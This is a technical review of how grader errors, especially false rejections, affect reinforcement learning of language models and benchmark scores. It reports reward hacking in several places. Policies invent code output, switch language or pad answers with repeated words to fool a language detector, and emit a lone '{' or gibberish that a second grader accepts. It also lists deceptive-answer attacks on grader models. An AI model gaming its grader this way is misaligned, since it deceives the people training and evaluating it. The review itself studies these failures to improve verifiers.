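Qwen's score fell by only 1.5 percentage points even when the grader rejected half of its correct answers. False acceptances that the policy could trigger did far more damage. When writing "python" earned a reward, the policy began to write code and invent the output. Rewarding near misses left the policy little to learn from, because almost every rollout earned a reward by about step 50.

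The grader's error rate at the start of training poorly predicted the quality of the trained model. In one variation, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses the grader accepted, allowing only those on one side of the right answer. This grader made fewer errors at first, but training with it produced a worse model.

False rejections generally did only mild harm, but OLMo was an exception. It lost 13.5 points when the grader rejected half of its correct answers, more than twice what it lost when the grader accepted half of its wrong ones. It also lost 8.9 points when the grader required the marker, but only 0.5 when the grader prohibited it.

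Egashira and colleagues say that false rejections delay the policy, which later reaches a similar accuracy. OLMo's 80.0% fits this description only if the policy was still delayed at step 500. This is plausible because the learning rate shrinks towards zero near the end of a run, leaving a policy that is behind little chance to catch up. Egashira and colleagues also trained a larger model, OLMo3-32B, for only 250 steps. Its delayed runs finished further behind the error-free run, which they attribute to the shorter training.

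Qwen may also have had less to learn. Making its output less random, without any training, raised its accuracy from 21% to 53%, while the same change raised OLMo's only from 16% to 28%. A model that mostly needs to become more consistent can probably still improve when it loses half of its rewards.

### Changing the form of the answer

The harshest rule in the study rejected every correct answer in English. The false rejection rate was close to 100% at first because the models almost always answered in English.

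Suppose that one rollout in 100 was in another language and that a fifth of those were correct. With 256 rollouts per step, the policy would earn only about one reward every two steps, but each would have a large effect. In a group of four, a single rewarded rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58, so the update favours whatever set that rollout apart, including its language. As answers in that language become more common, correct sums start to earn rewards regularly and the policy can improve at arithmetic.

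The FRR fell quickly, and accuracy followed with a longer delay than under the marker rules. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words, which caused langdetect, the language identification program, to misclassify its answers. Gupta and Joshi mention a milder case from the xVerify study, in which a policy learned to append a box command so that Math-Verify would accept its answers.

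#### Whether this is harmless

The adaptation does no lasting harm if only the final number matters. But someone who asks a question in English probably wants an answer in English, and nobody wants the repeated words. The error-free grader in this study checked only the number, so neither problem lowered an answer's score.

Adaptation to the grader can also make training look more productive than it is. If a policy drops a format that the grader was rejecting and the false rejection rate falls from 50% to zero, its average reward doubles, even if it gets as many answers right as before.

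An experiment with another kind of grading error suggests how much a model can gain from learning the required format alone. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and penalized responses that lacked a properly marked code block. In one setting, each group of rollouts had a 50% chance of having all its test results inverted, so on average the results gave no useful signal. The share of tests passed still rose from 49% before training to 60% at the best checkpoint. The inversion did not affect the format penalty, which probably accounts for much of the gain, although choosing the best checkpoint also inflates the figure.

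Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for putting any answer in a box, right or wrong. This improved its average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. Learning to present an answer properly is useful, but a benchmark score doesn't distinguish it from better reasoning.

Whether avoiding a form makes the reasoning itself worse probably depends on what else goes with that form. Egashira and colleagues studied this for false acceptances by rewarding particular three-word phrases. Rewarding phrases common in correct answers led to a plateau, while rewarding phrases common in wrong answers led to collapse. The reverse should hold for rejections. If a grader rejected a layout that the policy used mainly when it reasoned carefully, the policy would learn to reason less carefully. They didn't test this, and banning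 the equation marker seems to have done little harm.

False rejections can also interact with false acceptances. One grader rejected English answers but accepted any non-English answer that contained "Certainly", even if the sum was wrong. Qwen switched to Chinese and rarely wrote "Certainly", and its learning was only delayed. OLMo's performance collapsed completely, although rewarding "Certainly" without rejecting English had left it at 54%. Perhaps OLMo's tendency to repeat English words led it to repeat "Certainly", which would get its answers accepted without any arithmetic.

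### False rejections by a real checker

A rule about English or equation markers applies to every problem, so a policy can learn to avoid triggering it on all of them. But real false rejections often depend on the wording of a single answer key.

Xu and colleagues measured false rejections in their training run with Qwen2.5-7B, where Prime Verifier alone supplied the rewards. According to the language models' verdicts, it wrongly rejected about 20% of all rollouts on average. If half of the rollouts were correct, the false rejection rate was about 40%.

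This is far above the rough estimate of 10% for the same checker on the full dataset, and the choice of questions may be one reason. To get hard questions, Xu and colleagues chose ones that a reasoning model had passed only once in four attempts. If they used Prime Verifier to grade those attempts, they will have selected many questions that were hard to grade rather than hard to solve.

By the end of training, 46.7% of the questions had at least one wrongly rejected rollout. Xu and colleagues suggest that this figure rose because the model was exploring more answer formats. But the figure is cumulative and can't fall, so its rise is weak evidence for that explanation.

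The final value is more informative. Each question had received 96 rollouts by then. More than half of the questions had no errors, and the affected questions lost about 43% of their rollouts on average. If the errors had been random, nearly every question would have had at least one.

The policy therefore kept losing rewards on the same questions. It had no obvious way to learn that the answer key for the clock question was a full sentence, when "stopped" was enough of an answer. It may have adapted to some of the checker's patterns, since the false rejection rate would have fallen if the policy became more accurate while the share of all answers wrongly rejected stayed near 20%. But unlike the policies in the arithmetic experiment, it didn't learn to overcome the problem.

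False rejections did the most harm early in training, when they left the most prompts without any reward, but some of the harm remained at the end. Gupta and Joshi report that after 12 passes through the data, accuracy was 51.82% with the rule-based checker and 54.46% when a small language model rechecked the checker's rejections.

### Random errors in a coding task

The two graders with a J of 0.3 were part of a larger coding experiment, in which Rad and colleagues compared different mixtures of random errors. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems while flipping the test verdicts at fixed rates, then measured how many of 594 other problems the model solved at the first attempt. Before this training, it solved about 12.8%. The results are averages of five runs.

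| FRR | FAR | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

All the runs were the same length, so slower learning shows up as lower accuracy. Training with the perfect grader raised accuracy by 8 points. The grader with a J of 0.7 produced 73% of that gain, and the two with a J of 0.3 produced 40% and 23%.

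J is negative in the last row, which false rejections alone can't cause. Rad and colleagues note that responses that ran out of space also received no reward, which may have made the true J in that run even lower.

At a J of 0.3, models trained with false rejections outscored those trained with false acceptances by only about eight problems out of 594. The arithmetic experiment doesn't establish which error is worse. Its graders with 50% random errors all had a J of 0.5, yet false rejections harmed Qwen less than false acceptances did and harmed OLMo more. In theory, false rejections do more harm than false acceptances once a policy succeeds more than half of the time. That could explain OLMo's result, but Qwen's success rate also passed 50%, so the success rate can't be the whole explanation.

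### How much error training tolerates

According to Gupta and Joshi, the papers by Plesner and colleagues and by Zhu and Kang don't contradict each other, though their titles seem to, because one is about random flips and the other is about wrong answer keys that match the model's own mistakes.

Plesner and colleagues trained on 374 short programming problems with three tests each. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they inverted every test result for its group of 16 rollouts with a fixed probability. With an error-free grader, the model passed 89.0% of tests late in training. Flipping up to 20% of groups lowered this by less than one point, and flipping 30% lowered it by two. However, the confidence intervals are wide and are consistent with a loss of 2.9 points at 20%. At 40%, the best checkpoint was 8.3 points worse than with error-free training.

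Zhu and Kang replaced the answer keys in a mathematics dataset with answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had been marked wrong. Earlier researchers had trained on the same data and reported little harm. But 16.4% of the answers in this "100% wrong" data were correct. They had been falsely rejected, either because the original key listed only one of several valid answers or because a checker had missed an equivalent one. After removing them, Zhu and Kang found that training on the wrong keys lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 9.0 points compared with training on correct ones.

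They also tested errors that people had made, using 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. They found that 62% of the examples needed correction. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the original examples gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

#### Testing the explanation

The type of error matters a lot. By the evaluation late in the programming runs, the policy had seen each problem about 33 times. With 20% of groups flipped, the update pushed the policy in the wrong direction about seven of those times and in the right direction the other 26. A wrong answer key pushes it in the wrong direction every time.

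A wrong key rejects every correct answer and, unlike false rejection alone, also accepts one particular wrong answer. The FRR on that problem is therefore 100%, and J is 1 − 1 − FAR, or −FAR, which is negative whenever the policy sometimes gives that wrong answer. This is likely when the keys are taken from the policy's own mistakes. The average reward was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with the correct ones, so the policy found the wrong answers easily.

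But Gupta and Joshi's explanation leaves out a simpler difference: the headline results come from different error rates. With only 10% of the keys wrong, accuracy fell by 1.5 points, not far from the losses Plesner and colleagues found with 10% to 30% of groups flipped. At low error rates, the two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest.

Random errors aren't always mild, either. When Plesner and colleagues flipped the results of individual rollouts instead of whole groups, a 10% flip rate lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, though they ran this only twice. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were flipped, even though J was still 0.4, which should only have slowed learning.

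#### When a delay becomes a loss

Gupta and Joshi argue that a delay becomes a loss of accuracy when training stops after a fixed number of steps. The results with random errors mostly support this. In the coding experiment by Rad and colleagues, worse graders left the model further behind after the same number of steps, and the shorter OLMo3-32B runs had larger gaps. But none of these studies kept training a delayed model until it caught up, so they don't show that it would have.

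Zhu and Kang stopped training after three passes through the data because they saw no further improvement, so a fixed training budget can't explain the damage from wrong answer keys. A fixed budget may not fully explain the lower final accuracy with Prime Verifier either, since a question whose correct answers are always rejected contributes nothing however long training lasts. El Mansouri and colleagues found losses of up to 30.7 points from random errors when they used both a fixed budget and a KL penalty.

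#### What the dispute leaves out

Neither paper isolates false rejections. The flips in the programming experiment reward wrong programs as often as they reject correct ones, and a wrong answer key also causes both kinds of error. Zhu and Kang set aside errors in the checking program as "often fixable engineering issues" and focus on the answer keys.

Plesner and colleagues varied the two error rates separately, but their design couldn't distinguish the effects. One random draw determined whether all passing tests in a group were marked as failing, and another determined whether all failing tests were marked as passing. When only one of these happened, all the rewards in the group were equal and every advantage was zero, so the policy learned equally little from false rejections and false acceptances. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper as advice to prioritize precision, but the paper itself cautions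 that this experiment can't show such a preference.

They also replaced the tests with language-model graders, and the results hint that false acceptances can harm training. The policy's best score was 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter grader and 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter one. Both graders accepted over 90% of correct results, so false rejections are unlikely to explain the gap. The smaller grader had lower precision, and its rewards kept rising while the policy's true score fell. But there was only one run with each grader, and each graded a different policy's outputs.

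The direct evidence on false rejections therefore comes mainly from the arithmetic, coding and Prime Verifier experiments. Policies in these experiments nearly always improved despite false rejections, but they often finished a few points lower. In the worst case, OLMo finished more than 13 points lower.

### Which models and tasks the evidence covers

Gupta and Joshi's survey includes 46 studies that train a policy, and 44 of them use a Qwen model. Most use mathematics, and few of the policies have more than 32 billion parameters. OLMo's results suggest that Qwen's tolerance of false rejections may not be typical.

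Qwen2.5-Math seems to have memorised some test questions, which makes its results harder to interpret. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, it could complete the text of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. In one study, random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. If random rewards can produce most of the gain, a small loss from a faulty grader on this benchmark is poor evidence that the grader's errors were harmless. Zhu and Kang reduced the risk from memorisation by also testing on competition problems published after the model's release.

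The programming experiments used short, self-contained problems, and Plesner and colleagues evaluated on only 90 of them. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that measured the effect of grader errors on training coding agents. It is therefore unknown whether an agent would learn to guess the names and messages that hidden tests require, or would learn less from tasks with such tests.

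## Recovering wrongly rejected answers during training

The most direct way to recover wrongly rejected answers is to check the rejections again. A rule-based checker grades every answer, and a language model then re-examines only the rejected ones. This takes less computing power than having the model grade everything.

### What a second opinion does to the error rates

Suppose the model accepts a share a of the correct answers that the rule rejected, and a share b of the wrong ones. The combined error rates are

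new FRR = FRR × (1 − a)

new FAR = FAR + (1 − FAR) × b

The second opinion can turn a rejection into an acceptance but never the reverse, so FRR can only fall and FAR can only rise. If the rule has an FRR of 14% and an FAR of zero, and the model recovers 60% of the wrongly rejected answers, FRR falls to 5.6%. That adds 8.4 points to J, but J falls overall if the model accepts more than 8.4% of the wrong answers.

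J also understates the risk, because a policy may learn to trigger the language model's false acceptances.

### TinyV

Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a grader with 1.5 billion parameters, to re-examine Prime Verifier's rejections. Half of the answers in its 159,000 training examples were correct and half were wrong. Some were real rejected answers that two larger models had labelled, and others were correct answers that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had rewritten. TinyV takes the question, the answer key and the extracted answer, then outputs "True" or "False" without reasoning.

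This makes it fast enough for training, where it added about 6% to the time per step. A version that reasoned first gave similar results, but the training run took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, rule only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rule only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH-500 | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
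| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |

The average gains are 2.6 and 2.8 points, but they come largely from HardVerify-Math, whose problems were chosen because Prime Verifier had wrongly rejected an answer to each. Without that benchmark, the gains are 0.2 and 1.6 points. The true gains on the other three benchmarks may be larger than measured, because Prime Verifier graded the answers and may have rejected correct ones in forms that TinyV had rewarded. But Xu and colleagues trained on questions known to cause false rejections, so the gain on an ordinary dataset would probably be smaller.

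The TinyV paper reports no FAR for its verifier, so it is impossible to calculate how much the verifier raised J or to tell whether a policy could find and exploit the verifier's weaknesses.

### When the policy learns to fool the second grader

Huang and colleagues used the same design, with Math-Verify as the rule-based grader and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with no special training in grading, as the second grader. On a fixed set of responses, adding the model raised recall by about 3 points and kept precision above 98%. If 80% of the responses were correct, that precision would still allow an FAR of up to about 8%, which would lower J by more than the extra recall raised it.

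Training with the combination nonetheless gave Qwen2.5-7B a best average of 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when Math-Verify graded alone, though it took 25.7% longer. The gain was 3.6 points on general-science questions, where Math-Verify accepts fewer than half of the correct answers.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the second grader. Its recall on answers that Math-Verify had rejected rose from 49% to 62%, and its precision from 68% to 73%. But after about 450 training iterations with the improved grader, the policy's reward suddenly jumped. When GPT-4o regraded a sample of responses at each checkpoint, its grades showed no such improvement and were much lower towards the end. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of meaningless text. Its best average before the collapse was 55.6%, barely above the result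 with Math-Verify alone.

The rule offers no protection against this. It correctly rejects "{", but the rejection sends the answer to the model, which accepts it.

To see how common the weakness was, Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of deceptive answer on 471 problems. Fine-tuning their grader had raised the success rate of a misleading opening sentence from 21.7% to 35.0%. The original model was also vulnerable, accepting empty symbols in 23.6% of cases, although the policy never exploited this in training. Huang and colleagues suspect the policy was too weak to find the trick, so the original model may not be safe with a stronger policy.

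xVerify resisted these attacks much better. For six representative kinds, its 3-billion-parameter version accepted at most 1.1% of the deceptive answers. It gives its verdict without reasoning first, and Huang and colleagues think this leaves an attacker less text to steer. TinyV also answers directly, which may give it some of the same protection.

In training, xVerify's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. The policy trained with xVerify scored 21.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 20.4% when the untrained model gave the second opinion. The gain is small, given that xVerify recovers 78% of wrongly rejected answers on fixed data and the untrained model recovers 49%. But AIME answers are all whole numbers, so these scores are weak evidence of whether the policy improved on problems whose answers are harder to grade.

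### Correcting the update instead of the verdict

Cai and colleagues leave the verdicts alone and adjust the training update for the grader's error rates. Their backward correction needs both FRR and FAR. It replaces each reward r, which is 0 or 1, with

corrected reward = (r − FAR) / (1 − FRR − FAR)

The denominator is J. If FRR is 20% and FAR is 10%, J is 0.7, so an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A correct answer then receives 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 on average, and a wrong one receives 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, the same as with a perfect grader. But when J is small, dividing by it makes the rewards vary widely and can make training unstable.

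The forward correction avoids the division and needs only FRR. It multiplies the direction that makes a rollout more likely by

- FRR, if the grader accepted the rollout
- FRR − 1, if the grader rejected it

With an FRR of 20%, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. For a correct answer they average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and for a wrong answer they average −J. On average, the update therefore discourages wrong answers and neither encourages nor discourages correct ones directly. Correct answers still become more likely, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one.

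#### What the corrections can't change

Neither correction has an effect in ordinary GRPO. Each replaces the two possible rewards with two other numbers, but GRPO then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so rewards of 1.29 and −0.14 produce the same advantages as 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues point this out and skip the normalisation when they use their corrections.

Even then, the corrections have less effect than they appear to. In the backward version, Cai and colleagues subtract the average corrected reward of the other rollouts in the group. This cancels the FAR in the numerator and leaves the ordinary difference in reward divided by J. The correction therefore makes the update larger relative to the KL penalty but doesn't change the update's direction.

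The forward weights equal the original reward minus a constant, 1 − FRR. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge, though it does affect individual batches. So neither correction can identify which rejected answers were correct.

When the grader rejects all eight rollouts in a group, ordinary GRPO makes no update, but the forward correction does, and each rollout gets −0.8, including any correct ones. If the grader can't read the answer key for a question, this update discourages the right answer every time the question comes up.

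#### Learning only from rejections

Setting FRR to zero makes the forward weights 0 for accepted answers and −1 for rejected ones, so the policy learns only from rejections. Any method that learns only from rejections depends on those rejections being right. With a strong policy, nearly half of a grader's rejections can be wrong even if its FRR is 10% and its FAR is zero.

If the errors are random, the method still works on average, because the grader always rejects wrong answers and rejects correct ones only a tenth of the time. But if the grader always rejects correct answers written in a certain form, training penalizes those answers as strongly as wrong ones, and the accepted answers don't offset this.

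### Estimating FRR from appeals

To use either correction, a designer needs to know FRR while the policy is changing. Cai and colleagues estimate it by sending a random sample of rejected answers to TinyV, which they call an appeal. If they appeal a fraction q of the rejections, then

estimated false rejections = overturned appeals / q

estimated FRR = estimated false rejections / (estimated false rejections + accepted answers)

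Suppose the rule accepts 500 answers and rejects 500. TinyV re-examines 50 of the rejections, so q is 0.1, and overturns 10. The estimate is that the rule wrongly rejected 10 / 0.1 = 100 correct answers. If all 500 accepted answers are correct, there were 600 correct answers in total, and FRR is 100/600, or about 17%. (The formula in the paper's main text has a different denominator and would give an impossible FRR of 1,000% here. The appendix has the version above.)

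With a sample of 50, the 95% confidence interval for the share of rejections that are mistaken runs from about 11% to 33%, so FRR could be anywhere from 10% to 25%. Cai and colleagues reduce this uncertainty by averaging estimates over successive training steps, giving the previous estimate 90% of the weight.

Averaging doesn't remove the appeal grader's errors. If two of the 10 overturned answers were wrong, the rule rejected only about 80 correct answers, and its FRR was 14%.

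These errors may have been large in practice. In one run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Cai and colleagues appealed 8.1% of all rollouts to TinyV, which overturned 22.9% of those rejections. If they used their default q of 0.1, the rule had rejected 81% of rollouts, and the formula gives an FRR of about 49%. In the run that also used the forward correction, the same calculation gives about 78%. Huang and colleagues found an FRR of 6% to 14% for rule-based checkers on responses to questions from the same dataset.

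The checker in Cai and colleagues' experiment may have been unusually strict, or the policy may often have failed to box its answers. TinyV may also have overturned many correct rejections. Xu and colleagues trained it to compare an answer with a key, but Cai and colleagues describe its input as the problem and the model's solution. The forward correction depends so little on the estimated FRR that a large error in the estimate might not have done much harm.

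### How the corrections performed

#### Errors added on purpose

In their first experiment, Cai and colleagues randomly flipped verdicts to create an FRR of 20% and an FAR of 10%. Both corrections improved on uncorrected training and came close to training with a perfect grader. Uncorrected training lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 60.7% to 50.0%, but with either correction it stayed at about 61%.

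Cai and colleagues then tested the corrections with the wrong error rates. The backward correction did worse when the rates were too high, because this made its denominator too small. The forward correction's performance hardly changed, as expected if its constant makes no difference on average.

A harder test set the false rejection rate at 45% for forms such as decimals or answers without a box, and at 5% for standard forms. The false acceptance rate was 20% throughout. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% on six benchmarks before training and 17.6% after uncorrected training. It averaged 31.2% after training with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction.

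The theory doesn't explain this striking result. J was positive for both groups of answers, so uncorrected training should have improved the model, even if slowly. The corrected runs also left out GRPO's normalisation, which the uncorrected run apparently used. A run with uncorrected rewards and no normalisation would show how much of the gain came from the corrections.

#### A real checker's errors

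Cai and colleagues also trained four models with a rule-based checker and no added errors. The table gives average accuracy on the six benchmarks. "Appeals" means that answers whose rejections were overturned received a reward, with no correction to the update.

| Model | Rule only | Language model only | Rule with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
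| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Appeals alone made three of the four models worse, although Xu and colleagues had found that using TinyV to re-examine rejected answers helped. One difference is that they re-examined every rejection and used questions chosen because they caused false rejections. In the Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B run, appeals changed the reward for fewer than 2% of rollouts. It would be surprising if so few changes caused the whole 1.5-point drop, so part of it may be chance.

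Adding the forward correction beat the rule alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points. When Cai and colleagues gave each model eight attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, two of the models did better with the correction than with the rule alone, and two did slightly worse.

El Mansouri and colleagues estimate both of a reward model's error rates, then apply a similar correction for its errors. They report gains of up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. In Dr. GRPO, the correction amounts to dividing the average update by J.

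### Grading within the rule's verdicts

Tao and colleagues combine a rule with a reward model in a method called HERO. The rule sorts the rollouts for a prompt into accepted and rejected. Within each set, HERO rescales the reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. With s for the rescaled score, the reward is

- 1 − β + 2βs, if the rule accepted the answer
- −α + 2αs, if the rule rejected it

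Here α and β are small numbers that limit the reward model's influence. If both are 0.05, accepted answers get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05, and rejected ones between −0.05 and 0.05. The reward model can rank the rejected answers but can't score any of them above an accepted one.

A wrongly rejected answer therefore gains little when the rule accepts another answer in its group. Suppose one accepted answer has a reward of 0.95 and three rejected ones have 0.05, 0 and −0.05. GRPO gives the best rejected answer an advantage of −0.45 and the worst −0.70, so it discourages even the best one.

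HERO matters more when the rule rejects the whole group, because the model would learn nothing from that group under ordinary GRPO. If the reward model scores four rejected answers at 8, 4, 2 and 0, their rewards are 0.05, 0, −0.025 and −0.05. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small differences, and the top answer gets an advantage of +1.52. This recovers the top answer if it was correct, but if all four were wrong, it rewards the wrong answer that the reward model scored highest.

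HERO also gives more weight to prompts where the reward model's scores vary widely. If GRPO then divided by the standard deviation, it would cancel this weighting, just as it would cancel the corrections by Cai and colleagues.

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of 2,000 problems. The table gives average accuracy on four easy-to-grade benchmarks, then on two hard-to-grade ones, where GPT-4o judged the answers.

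| Training problems | Reward model only | Rule only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to grade | 56.4% / 54.6% | 58.3% / 57.1% | 62.0% / 66.3% |
| Hard to grade | 55.1% / 53.7% | 47.4% / 54.2% | 56.8% / 56.5% |
| Half of each | 55.1% / 54.0% | 56.1% / 58.9% | 58.8% / 64.1% |

HERO did best in every row, but probably not only because it recovered correct answers. On the hard-to-grade benchmarks, its largest gain over the rule came from training on easy-to-grade problems, where false rejections should be rare. Graded scores therefore seem to help even when the rule is right, perhaps because the policy learns from them which wrong answers came closest.

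The second row gives the best evidence about false rejections. Training with the rule alone left the model slightly below its starting score of 48.2% on the easy-to-grade benchmarks, while HERO raised the score to 56.8%. Training with the reward model alone raised it to 55.1%, so most of the gain didn't require combining the reward model with the rule.

Tao and colleagues also tested which half of the formula mattered more. Grading only the rejected answers raised accuracy on hard-to-grade benchmarks from 62.2% to 68.4%. Larger values of α worked better when the training set included hard-to-grade problems, where the rule's rejections are less reliable.

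### Rewards without a grader

VeriFree removes the grader. As Tao and colleagues describe it, the method trains the policy to make the reference answer more probable and performs about as well as methods that use a grader. In effect, the reward for a piece of reasoning is the probability that the policy would write the reference answer next. The method doesn't extract or compare answers, so a parsing failure can't cause a false rejection.

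It can still give too little credit to a paraphrase. In the question about the two clocks, the answer key was "A stopped clock shows the correct time more often." A policy may reason correctly and be about to answer "stopped" but still assign a low probability to that exact sentence.

Training compares rollouts with each other, so a low reward does no harm if it is equally low for all of them. But if two rollouts are correct and only one happens to use wording close to the answer key's, that one gets a larger reward, and the policy learns the key's phrasing as well as the reasoning.

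A related method, RLPR, averages the probabilities of the reference's tokens (words or parts of words), which reduces the effect of a single unexpected word. If the policy gives four of a reference's five tokens a probability of 0.9 and the fifth 0.01, the probability of the whole answer is 0.9⁴ × 0.01, or about 0.007, but the average is 0.72. A reference worded entirely differently from the policy's answer would still score low.

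### Comparing the evidence

The results are hard to compare because the researchers tested their methods on different kinds of grading error.

| Method | Errors during training | Change from uncorrected training, in points |
|---|---|---|
| TinyV | Prime Verifier's, on questions chosen for false rejections | +2.6 and +2.8 |
| Math-Verify with an untrained second grader | Math-Verify's, on a standard dataset | +2.3 |
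| Appeals alone | A rule-based checker's, on a standard dataset | −1.8 to +0.4 |
| Appeals and forward correction | A rule-based checker's, on a standard dataset | +1.4 to +2.4 |
| Backward correction | Added errors that depend on the answer's form | +13.6 |
| Forward correction | Added errors that depend on the answer's form | +14.3 |
| HERO | A rule-based checker's, on hard-to-grade problems | +9.4 (easy tests), +2.3 (hard tests) |
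| Noise-corrected GRPO | A reward model's | up to +6.7 |

The forward correction gained at least six times as much when errors were added artificially as when they came from a real checker. The added errors included accepting 20% of wrong answers, whereas real rule-based checkers accept few, so the larger gain is weak evidence of what correcting false rejections alone would achieve. Someone who already uses a good rule-based checker on ordinary mathematics problems can more realistically expect a gain of about two points.

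Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where the second grader can compare a short answer with a key. In coding, when a hidden test rejects a working patch, the second grader has to decide whether the test demanded something the task didn't. A grader that is too lenient would reward broken code, and the policy would have far more ways to write a wrong answer that looks right than it does in mathematics.

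## How false rejections distort evaluation scores

A benchmark score is the share of answers that the grader accepts, which can differ from the share that are correct. If a model's true accuracy is p, the grader accepts a fraction 1 − FRR of its correct answers and a fraction FAR of its wrong ones:

observed score = p × (1 − FRR) + (1 − p) × FAR

Suppose a grader rejects 10% of correct solutions and accepts no incorrect ones. A model with a true accuracy of 80% then scores 72%, and one with 90% scores 81%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still ranks higher.

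### Estimating the true accuracy

The score formula simplifies to FAR + J × p, so anyone who knows the two error rates can work backwards:

p = (observed score − FAR) / J

In the example, a score of 72% gives 0.72/0.9, or 80%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The calculation is impossible when J is zero, because every model then gets the same expected score whatever its accuracy. A small J magnifies uncertainty in the score. If J is 0.5, an uncertainty of 3 points in the score becomes 6 points in the estimate. Uncertainty about the error rates also makes the estimate less precise. If FAR is zero and FRR could be anything from 5% to 15%, a score of 72% could mean a true accuracy anywhere from 76% to 85%.

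The formula sometimes gives a true accuracy above 100%. For example, a score of 93% with an assumed FRR of 10% implies a true accuracy of 103%. Chance can cause a small excess, but often the assumed FRR is wrong for that model because it comes from measurements of another model's answers.

False acceptances can also hide false rejections. If both error rates are 10%, a model with a true accuracy of 30% scores 34%, one at 50% scores 50%, and one at 90% scores 82%. The same grader overstates the accuracy of weak models and understates that of strong ones.

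### When the better model ranks lower

A grader can reverse a ranking if it rejects one model's correct answers more often than another's. Suppose model A has a true accuracy of 88% and the grader rejects 2% of its correct answers, so it scores 86.2%. Model B has a true accuracy of 92%, but the grader rejects 10% of its correct answers, so it scores 82.8%. Model B would score below model A if the grader rejected more than about 6.3% of model B's correct answers.

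A model's score can depend on how it writes its answers. Acceptance rates for correct answers in scientific notation ranged from 0% to 100% across the four checkers in Xin's audit. A model that usually writes answers this way could lose credit for all of them with one checker and none with another. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the method of extracting answers can change scores on the MATH dataset by up to 10 points.

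Technical failures can also affect models unequally. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that three of 48 problems counted as wrong for Gemini 3 Pro because its requests still failed after at least ten retries. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19%, and would have scored 25% if it had solved all three.

A model can also score higher if it has memorized the form that a grader expects, as GPT-5.2 apparently had when it added the unrequested `edit_only` parameter to Django. Suppose 15% of a benchmark's tasks require a detail that the instructions omit. Two models each write working code for 85% of tasks, including 85% of the tasks with omitted details. The first has memorized none of these details and scores 72%. The second has memorized half of them and scores 79%, although it is no better at programming.

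### Why strong models lose more

With a fixed false rejection rate, a more accurate model loses more points because it has more correct answers to lose. If the rate is 10%, a perfect model can score only 90%. At that rate, when a model's true accuracy rises from 90% to 98%, its real mistakes fall by four-fifths, but the share of its answers that the grader rejects falls only from 19% to 11.8%. At 98% accuracy, about five in six rejected answers are correct.

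Models near the top of a benchmark tend to have similar true accuracies, so a small difference in false rejection rate can decide which one ranks first. If two models are both 97% accurate, but the grader rejects 1% of one model's correct answers and 4% of the other's, their scores differ by about three points.

When the errors come from particular tasks, they can limit the score a model can honestly reach. OpenAI reports that frontier models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In an audit, it found that about 24% of those tasks had overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. A model that failed all the flagged tasks and passed everything else would score about 76%. The best model must therefore have passed some of them, perhaps by making the same choices as the original developers or remembering their code. Some of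 the flagged tasks may also have been fairer than the reviewers thought.

### Wrong and incomplete answer keys

A wrong answer key can favor a weaker model that makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. An incomplete key makes the result depend on which valid answer the model happens to give.

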